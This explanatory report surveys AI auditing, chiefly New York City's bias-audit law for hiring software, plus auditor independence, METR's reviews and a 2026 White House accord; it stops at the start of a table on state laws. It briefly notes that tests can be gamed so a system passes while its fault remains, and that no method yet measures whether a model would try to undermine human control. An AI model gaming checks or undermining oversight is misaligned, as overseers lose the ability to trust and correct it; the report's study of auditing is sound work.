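# Why AI audits are hard to run: auditor roles, missing information, gamed metrics and fast releases

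## What an AI audit is and the steps it involves

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. An auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion to people who could not easily check for themselves, such as a regulator, a customer or the public. The system may be a small program that ranks job applicants, or a general-purpose model that writes software and answers questions on almost any subject.

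AI auditing is a young practice. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "algorithm audit" to researchers who were looking for discrimination on online platforms about a decade earlier. Journalists and academics ran the first well-known audits, and in 2021 New York City passed a rule that requires audits of hiring software. Even so, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told the interviewers for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". For the most capable systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found a growing field of outside testing at the end of 2025, but not yet the rigorous kind of audit it describes.

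### The parts of an audit

Suppose a hospital hires a testing firm to find out whether a program that flags high-risk patients misses more women than men. The firm is the auditor and the hospital is the auditee. The object of the audit is the program, and the criterion is the largest acceptable gap between women and men. The evidence is past patient records and the program's output on them. The conclusion is the firm's finding on whether the program meets the criterion. The audience is whoever can read that conclusion, which might be the hospital's board, a regulator or the patients.

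Some auditors examine the data, performance and results of a particular AI system, while others examine how a company develops and oversees all its systems. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole company when it builds frontier AI (models no more than about a year behind the best). They worry that an auditor who tests a component in isolation will draw a conclusion about the whole that the test cannot support.

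Criteria need the most care. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires each criterion to be a condition that an auditor can observe or verify, so that the evidence settles whether the auditee meets it. "The system is fair" does not qualify. The paper's criteria for New York's hiring law include that the company has someone accountable for the risk of bias, has defined that person's duties, and can show that the person carried them out before the audit.

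Lam and colleagues, who are affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, describe two ways to get evidence. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In an indirect verification, the auditee runs them and submits the results, and the auditor checks the quality of the work, for instance by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. They prefer indirect verification, partly because auditors who run the tests end up judging their own work. That concern is fair, but indirect verification relies heavily on the auditee. Brundage and colleagues describe an extreme case of such reliance in aviation, in which Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

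An audit's conclusion deserves more confidence when the auditor has examined more. Auditors call this confidence assurance, and financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for frontier AI companies. The first matches the best practice they could find at the end of 2025. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company.

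### What an audit is not

People confuse several other checks with audits, which makes it easy to claim more than anyone has shown. Audit-washing is using a weak or narrow audit to claim that a system is safe or fair. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of measuring the accuracy of software that predicts "criminality" from personal data without asking whether anyone should build it.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In August 2025, for example, the company Irregular published an evaluation of the cybersecurity capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. An auditor can use such a result as evidence, but someone must first decide how much capability is too much.

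Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Twitter did this in public in 2021, when it released the code that cropped users' pictures and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate bias or harm. A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that it has none, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

An impact assessment examines what harm a system might cause and usually produces a list of risks ranked by priority. One example is the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about an automated decision system. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) point out in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* that in financial auditing, a risk assessment is only one part of the planning stage.

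A management system certificate is the hardest to tell apart from an audit of an AI system, because it also comes from an audit. But that audit examines the organisation's procedures. A company can hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, even if no outsider has ever tested a particular model.

### Who audits

In a first-party audit, staff of the company that built the system check it themselves. They usually have good access, but their findings rarely reach the public. In a well-known exception, the press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as when an employer tests a screening product before buying it. In a third-party audit, an organisation that neither built nor uses the system checks it, whoever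 pays for the work.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* uses the terms differently. It counts outsiders hired by the company as second-party auditors and only those with no contract as third-party auditors. This difference led to a dispute when Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed an outside study of its product as a "third-party audit". Researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The wider definition of "third-party" is easier to apply, since companies normally pay for their own financial audits too, but it works only if the audit report states who paid.

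ProPublica's study of a criminal risk score is a third-party audit under either definition. It showed that the score more often wrongly marked Black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend. Lam and colleagues would not call outside investigations like this audits, because they reserve the word for checks by auditors with formal access to the system. That seems too strict, since ProPublica had evidence, a criterion and a public conclusion, and few commissioned audits have had as much influence.

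### Three kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what the auditor can see:

- With black-box access the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. This is enough to run a set of test questions or to try attacks by hand.
- With white-box access the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). The auditor can then search for attacks automatically, study how the model produces an output, or train it further to see whether a hidden ability emerges.
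- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, documents, internal test results and staff.

"Grey-box" access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access. For example, an auditor might see the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access is separate from this scale, because an auditor can have either the documents or the weights without the other.

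*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the model's design, and lets an auditor repeat queries easily. The paper adds that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if ordinary users get the same version as the auditor and the model behaves the same way outside a test.

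Papers define "white-box access" differently. Brundage and colleagues include training data in it, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that white-box access usually excludes training data. An agreement to provide "white-box access" therefore needs to list what that access includes.

### What financial auditors can rely on

Many proposals for AI auditing are modeled on financial auditing, which relies heavily on work that other people did beforehand.

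Financial auditors work from agreed rules for preparing accounts and for auditing them, including what counts as adequate evidence. AI auditors have many documents to draw on but little agreement on standards. Ojewale and colleagues counted 75 statements of principle and similar texts among the resources they collected, but only 7% of respondents to the 2022 survey behind *Who Audits the Auditors?* used a standard framework for the whole audit.

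Finance also has licensed auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them for misconduct. Brundage and colleagues were still proposing a comparable body for AI in January 2026.

A company's accounts describe a year that is over, so later actions can't change what it earned in that year. But an AI developer can change a model the week after the audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

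Finally, audits depend on records. Businesses keep their books in a common form, partly because auditors and tax authorities will ask for them. AI developers often regard documentation as optional and slow, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), and the rules on what they must write down are vague and weakly enforced. An AI auditor may therefore have to reconstruct how a company chose its training data before judging whether the choice was sound.

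Financial auditing has also had failures. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, while Enron was paying the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, and the public tends to believe that they guarantee more than they do. An AI audit that copied every part of financial auditing would have these problems too.

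### What practitioners reported in 2022 and 2023

Two interview studies describe audit work before most of today's rules and models existed. Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released and while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. All came from the private sector, so the study provides little information about journalists or public bodies.

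The auditors complained most often about uncertainty. Clients asked what the coming rules would require, and the auditors could not answer because regulators did not have answers yet. A more basic problem was that many companies could not say where their data were, how they had collected them or which models used them. "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits," one British auditor said. Some auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to build an inventory of their models.

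The audits followed the same stages as financial ones (planning, performing and reporting), but reporting was limited, and the reports were almost entirely for the client's own use. Many auditors had no measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and a few had not considered the question before. They rarely spoke to the people the systems affected. Schiff and colleagues see this as a field in transition rather than a failure, and they credit the auditors with turning vague rules into usable procedures. Still, a confidential report to the client is hard to distinguish from consulting, as several auditors said of their own work.

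Ojewale and colleagues studied audit tools, a term they use for anything from software to checklists. They catalogued 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023, and interviewed 35 practitioners, including journalists, academics and officials. More than 180 of the tools help people set or manage standards, and more than 110 measure performance. Fewer than 50 help to discover harms, and only two help to communicate the results.

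Access to data was among the obstacles these practitioners mentioned most. Platforms could ask what a researcher intended to study before granting access, which gave them advance notice. Researchers who collected data on their own risked legal trouble or retaliation. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of a team studying its advertising. Once auditors had the data, making sense of it took most of the effort, and one government auditor put it at 90% of the work. A journalist in the study, however, called inside access a possible trap because the company decides what the visitor sees, and preferred to analyse the outputs that reach real people.

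### The steps in order

An audit of any size passes through six steps, and each has its own characteristic obstacle.

1. Choose the auditor. The company under audit often picks and pays the auditor, and no established licence tells outsiders who is competent.
2. Agree the terms. Frontier developers have mostly used one-off confidential contracts, which let them influence the scope, the timing and what the public gets to read.
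3. Get the information. Most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access at the end of 2025, and in ordinary companies the records an auditor needs may not exist.
4. Measure. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers on them and leave the underlying fault in place.
5. Check real use. A test of the model alone misses how staff and customers use it, and the people it affects seldom have a say in what the auditor looks for.
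6. Renew. Companies often update a system without letting the auditor back in, and some of the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed returned to find that the client had stopped using the system altogether.

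## A simple audit from start to finish: New York City's checks on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows all six steps on a small scale. The measurement takes little more than division, and employers must publish the results, so outsiders can check how well the audits work. The city passed the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants for jobs or promotions. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

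### What the law requires

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the auditor must compare how applicants fare by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The employer must then publish a summary that gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results.

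The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses, at least ten business days before using it. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, but candidates have no general right to be assessed by a human instead. Some legal summaries go further than the city's guidance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), for example, describes a right to "opt out".

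Most employers lease their hiring software from a vendor, but the employer must make sure it is audited. Wright and colleagues attribute this to the city's limited jurisdiction, which covers employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product and let customers link to it, but if nobody has done an audit, the employer faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The employer may know little about how the software works, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's systems and training data.

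The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. It rules out only people who work for the employer or the vendor, who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in either company.

The law sets no pass mark, so readers of an audit must judge the results by their own criteria. An employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can publish the result and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those claims.

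### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 men and 42 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84 for women and 1 for men.

Readers usually judge the impact ratio by the four-fifths rule. Under guidelines from 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, which is an impact ratio below 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact". The women in the example are just above that threshold, at 0.84. If the software had advanced 39 of them instead of 42, their ratio would have been 0.78. Because the four-fifths rule is a rough guide and not the legal test for discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason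 to investigate, but a higher one does not clear the employer.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Auditors leave these people out of the ratio, and the summary only has to include their number. Suppose another 40 people applied without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The published ratio is still 0.84, but the true one depends on the sex of each of those 40 people.

| The 40 undeclared applicants | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Lower impact ratio |
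|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50 of 100 (50%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.84, for women |
| The 10 who advanced were men, the other 30 women | 60 of 110 (55%) | 42 of 130 (32%) | 0.59, for women |
| The 10 who advanced were women, the other 30 men | 50 of 130 (38%) | 52 of 110 (47%) | 0.81, for men |

The two lower rows are extreme cases, and the truth probably lies somewhere between them. But the undeclared applicants, though only a sixth of the total, are enough to turn a modest gap into a severe one or reverse its direction. The city forbids audits that use inferred demographic data, so an auditor can't fill in the missing data by guessing applicants' race or sex from, say, their names. The ban keeps guesswork out of the results but leaves the data incomplete.

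### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or types of job. Eleven firms had done the audits, and 31 organisations had posted them. Six researchers copied the results into a common format and checked each entry against the original.

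The search alone took hundreds of hours. The city has no central collection of audit reports, and employers post them on careers pages, in privacy policies or in individual job descriptions. The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap suggests that the public can see little of the market, but it does not measure lawbreaking, because some tracking software may do little more than store applications.

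In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios were for race, or for race and sex combined, and none were for sex alone. This finding is compatible with the earlier result from the data of Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so a small share of low ratios can leave many audits with at least one. Some of the groups are also tiny, so their ratios can vary widely by chance.

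#### Missing demographic data

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several the undeclared applicants far outnumbered the declared ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible ratio for each group. Suppose a group has *n* declared applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and the audit has *x* undeclared applicants. If all the undeclared applicants belong to this group and none advanced, the group's selection rate is *s* / (*n* + *x*). If they all belong to it and all advanced, the rate is (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). Dividing each rate by the reported rate of the most-selected group gives the two ratios.

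For the women in the example, the limits on the selection rate are 42/140 and 82/140. With the men's rate fixed at 0.50, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.60 to 1.17. (The table's 0.59 is slightly lower because it lets the men's rate change too.)

By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure takes the worst case for each group separately, even though the same undeclared people can't belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed instead that undeclared applicants were divided between groups in the same proportions as declared ones, the share fell to 28%. They doubt that assumption too, because earlier research suggests it is unlikely to hold. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether many of the published ratios are fine.

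Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how often undeclared applicants advanced, which the law does not require. In the example, knowing that 10 of the 40 advanced narrows the range for women from 0.60–1.17 to 0.65–0.95, again with the men's rate held fixed. The auditor already has this number or can easily get it, because calculating it doesn't require knowing anyone's sex or race.

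#### Pooled data and test data

Employers who use the same tool may pool their data for an audit. The city lets an employer rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The jobs do not have to be similar, so a bank's published audit could rest almost entirely on applications to airlines and clothing shops. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

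They also noticed identical figures in audits posted by different companies. The airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug maker Pfizer and the retailer Burlington all seemed to have published results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by HireVue, a vendor of interview and assessment software. DCI Consulting Group had done all four audits. Pooling is lawful and could plausibly explain the match, but the reports didn't make clear what had happened, so a job applicant who compared JetBlue's audit with Pfizer's could easily mistake one set of evidence for two.

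When an employer lacks enough historical data, the auditor may use "test data", meaning any data that did not come from real use of the tool. The city sets no standard for test data beyond requiring an explanation in the summary. About 16% of the reports relied on test data and 75% on historical data. (The researchers could not identify the type in the rest.) In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will show no bias on average whatever tool is being audited. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Neither result is much evidence of how the software treats people.

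#### The wrong cut-off

Some tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these tools, the law replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Using the median makes results easy to compare, but few employers advance exactly half their applicants.

If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, meaning the rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the ratio is 0.25. An auditor could fully comply with the law and still miss this gap. Gerchick and colleagues propose that auditors measure gaps at every point in the range of scores, and that reports include the thresholds employers set.

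#### Disagreement over the sum itself

The law requires auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest one, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did, because the auditor had divided by the rate of a group that was not selected most often. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools, which followed an aggregation method that the firm described in its reports.

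The choice of comparison group can determine whether a result falls above or below the four-fifths line. Suppose three racial groups have selection rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.42. The third group's ratio to the highest rate is 0.70. But if the first group makes up less than 2% of the data, the city lets the auditor exclude it, and excluding it raises the third group's ratio to 0.84. The exclusion is reasonable because rates for very small groups are unreliable, but in practice it often removed the results for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives.

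A reader also has to know what "selected" means in each audit. HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, published audits of tools that detect plagiarism and analyse images of test-takers. Applicants would not want to be selected by these tools, so a lower ratio is better for a group, the reverse of the usual reading. Gerchick and colleagues left these audits out of their analysis for that reason.

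#### Vanishing reports and generous verdicts

Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit each year for any tool still in use. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. A vendor may update a tool several times between audits, so without a version number it was hard to know whether a changed ratio reflected different applicants or different software. The summary must include the date the employer first used the tool, but this was missing from 86% of the audits.

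Since the law sets no pass mark, some auditors and vendors gave their own verdicts. One dashboard coloured every result green based only on test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI declared that a matching tool from the vendor Eightfold had "passed", even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm with a failing verdict. This may partly reflect which clients choose to publish, but it leaves readers little reason to rely on a pass. Gerchick and colleagues suggest public rules for turning results into a verdict, like those financial auditors have.

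### Employers who published nothing

Wright and colleagues studied what job seekers could find under the law. Five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The data don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, explains which tools are covered. The law applies to software that decides on its own who gets an interview, and to software that removes candidates whom human reviewers have already picked. If an employer combines the software's score with scores from human reviewers, the law applies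 only when the software's score has the most weight.

The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the two scores equal weight, even if it covers a competitor that uses the same software on the same kind of applicants. Whether an employer needs an audit can depend on a line in an internal hiring policy that no outsider will read. Wright and colleagues also think it reasonable to expect employers and their lawyers to look for legal ways to stay out of scope.

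They call the result "null compliance", meaning that an investigator finds no audit but lacks the information to say whether the employer needed one. The term doesn't imply that the employer did anything wrong. An employer might have posted nothing because it uses no such tool, or because it has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the report where nobody would look, or commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Some of these explanations are lawful and some are not, and an outsider can't tell which one applies.

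Employers with poor results have a financial incentive not to publish them. The maximum penalty for a single continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to bring such a case. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8, since employers with worse figures could choose not to publish them. If so, the published audits make hiring software in general look fairer than it is, and collecting more of them under the same rules would not correct that bias.

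Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before they start using a tool. Nobody would then have to search careers pages for audits, but employers could still decide that the law did not apply to them. To close that gap, the city could, for example, also require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement explaining how it weighs the output and, if it considers itself exempt, why. The city could then check whether these statements were true.

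### How the city enforced the law

The department assigned to enforce the law had little preparation for the job. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". According to the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the previous city administration had given the department no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first" approach and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

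In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. It found the system ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. (Both work for DCI, which sells audits under the law and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

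None of the 17 potential violations has been proved. Still, two public bodies reviewed the same companies and reached very different counts. Expertise seems to explain part of the difference. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to help with technical questions, but the department made little use of that help.

The choice of companies matters at least as much. According to Timko and Schmidt, the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that had published nothing could not have been in the sample, so the department checked only companies that had done at least part of what the law required.

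Complaints were supposed to catch the rest, but the department received only two about hiring tools in the whole period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department cited the low number of complaints as evidence that employers were complying, but these failures make it weak evidence. Even a perfect phone line would not solve the deeper problem that rejected applicants seldom know whether software played any part.

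The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, use the city's technical experts, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations in the Comptroller's report.

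Sources disagree on whether the department may search for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no such investigative powers. According to Timko and Schmidt's summary of the Comptroller's audit, the law allows proactive enforcement, but the department rarely used it.

The department changed direction in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division for the department. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions among Levine's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

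The law itself does not yet reflect this. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reviewed the law in August and described no new rules and no penalties. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which took effect early in the year, orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but leaves the audit requirement unchanged. In May a council member proposed a new office to take complaints about AI. Employers can sensibly assume that the old leniency won't last, because the Comptroller's report has already shown the department where to look.

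### What the law achieved

Schiff and colleagues found that private auditors reported almost entirely to their clients, so before Local Law 144 almost nobody outside a company could read an audit of its hiring software. About two months after enforcement of the law began, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies' results (*NYC AI Audit Law*). By November 2024 there were 116 audits, which Gerchick and colleagues have compiled into an open dataset, the first public collection of such audits.

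Most of the criticism above depends on that record. Researchers could object to the random scores, repeated figures and missing demographic data because employers had to post their audit results online. A confidential audit might have all of these faults without any outsider knowing. The law also created work for a new group of auditors and gave them a common calculation, and their arguments about it have exposed ambiguities that a drafting committee might never have noticed.

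Its effect on employers is harder to judge. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Applicants may have gained if those tools were biased. But the employers presumably went back to human screening, and no law requires them to measure or publish the bias of their recruiters. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

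Gerchick and colleagues recommend several clerical changes. Employers would send each audit to the city, keep old audits online at a fixed address, and state which version of the tool they use and when they started using it. Other changes they recommend would need political agreement, such as adding age and disability to the groups that auditors compare, or deciding what an employer must do after a bad result.

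Two other states, Connecticut and Illinois, have so far chosen to require notices instead of bias audits. Connecticut's law on the same kind of software, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires more detailed notices. Courts there may still consider an employer's own tests for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone intended it. An Illinois employer can therefore break the state's AI rules because of a gap in outcomes between groups that it never had to measure, while New York's audit law requires employers to measure the gap but not to close it.

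## Choosing the auditor: who appoints, who pays and who is qualified

New York's hiring law leaves employers to choose and pay their own auditors, and bars only people with a direct stake in the tool or the companies behind it. Most AI audits work similarly. An auditor who depends on the audited company for this year's fee and next year's contract has a reason to find fewer problems. Someone else could appoint the auditor, but a company can refuse access to outsiders it did not invite. Few people are qualified to audit the most advanced models.

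### Six kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Who appoints | Who pays | Usual access | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Company management | The company, as salary | Almost everything | Managers ignore or bury the findings |
| Firm that the auditee hires | The auditee | The auditee | Whatever the contract grants | The firm accepts a narrow scope or goes easy on its client |
| Non-profit that takes no fee | The company, by invitation | Donors | The model, plus whatever else the company offers | The company withdraws the invitation |
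| Embedded evaluator | The company, by invitation | Donors or the company | Close to that of staff, at least on agreed topics | The evaluator comes to see things as the staff do |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Voluntary, unless a law compels it | It has too few experts, or its test misses the problem |
| Auditor whom a regulator assigns | The regulator | A common fund, often filled by fees from auditees | Whatever the law compels | The regulator has too few competent auditors to choose from |

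Internal teams usually see a problem first, but their employer can silence them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal reviewers may also prefer problems that are easy to measure. Critics faulted Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for focusing on fairness statistics and neglecting harder questions, such as privacy and whether the product worked.

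A hired auditor has a reputation to protect, but the client often controls what happens to the auditor's report. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and handled the publication itself, which Raji and colleagues cite as an example of how a company can manipulate a consultant's work. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that an auditor may also have helped design the controls it assesses. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would gain from strict rules on who may provide it. But the conflict is well known from financial auditing, where Enron's auditor earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it.

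A non-profit auditor can avoid taking fees from the labs. The best-known example is METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and says it takes no funding from frontier labs (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its critics think that refusing fees is not enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR accepts free use of the labs' models, possibly worth millions of dollars, and traces one of its grants to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Neither tie is as direct as a fee. A tester has to use the model, and free use does little harm if the tester publishes its value.

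Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, don't depend on the auditee for money, but they can still measure the wrong thing. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition software for years without comparing error rates between demographic groups. It started comparing them only after outside researchers published their own audit, *Gender Shades*. NIST then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues also fault the US Food and Drug Administration for relying on companies' own benchmarks when it assesses medical AI.

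The last kind of auditor, whom a regulator assigns, is the most independent on paper. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3:

- 0: the auditee reviews itself.
- 1: a second team does the audit but reports to the same managers.
- 2: the auditee pays a separate organisation.
- 3: someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, who has an enforceable right of access.

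They put most third-party algorithmic audits at grade 2. A non-profit like METR is hard to place on the scale, because the auditee doesn't pay it but does invite it and can stop inviting it, which we would miss if we asked only who pays.

### Is METR an auditor?

METR said in 2024 that it did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight of AI companies. It offered to run evaluations and to help governments or other auditors use its methods. Since then its work has moved closer to auditing. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

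A published review that compares a company's claims with the evidence is an audit in the ordinary sense, even if the reviewer calls it something else. But METR is hardly the "cop" in Curi's headline, because it cannot force a company to share information or act on its findings.

Some of the difficulty comes from the subject rather than from METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Even a fully independent auditor would need a criterion to judge against, but companies rarely make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

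### The White House accord

Six companies have nevertheless promised to hire an auditor within weeks. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

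1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This resembles how large companies organise their financial controls. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

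The accord set no dates, so the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the companies on December 3. Each company is to set up its internal team and engage an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee that meets on schedule may therefore have no external audit findings to discuss.

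The companies will also choose the auditors. Desai calls this part of the accord a critical gap because it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by inviting a large team to examine everything or by paying a consultancy for a short review of a few controls.

### State laws and federal bills

Three states passed laws on third-party audits of AI in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. (The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of them.)

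| State | Law | What it does |
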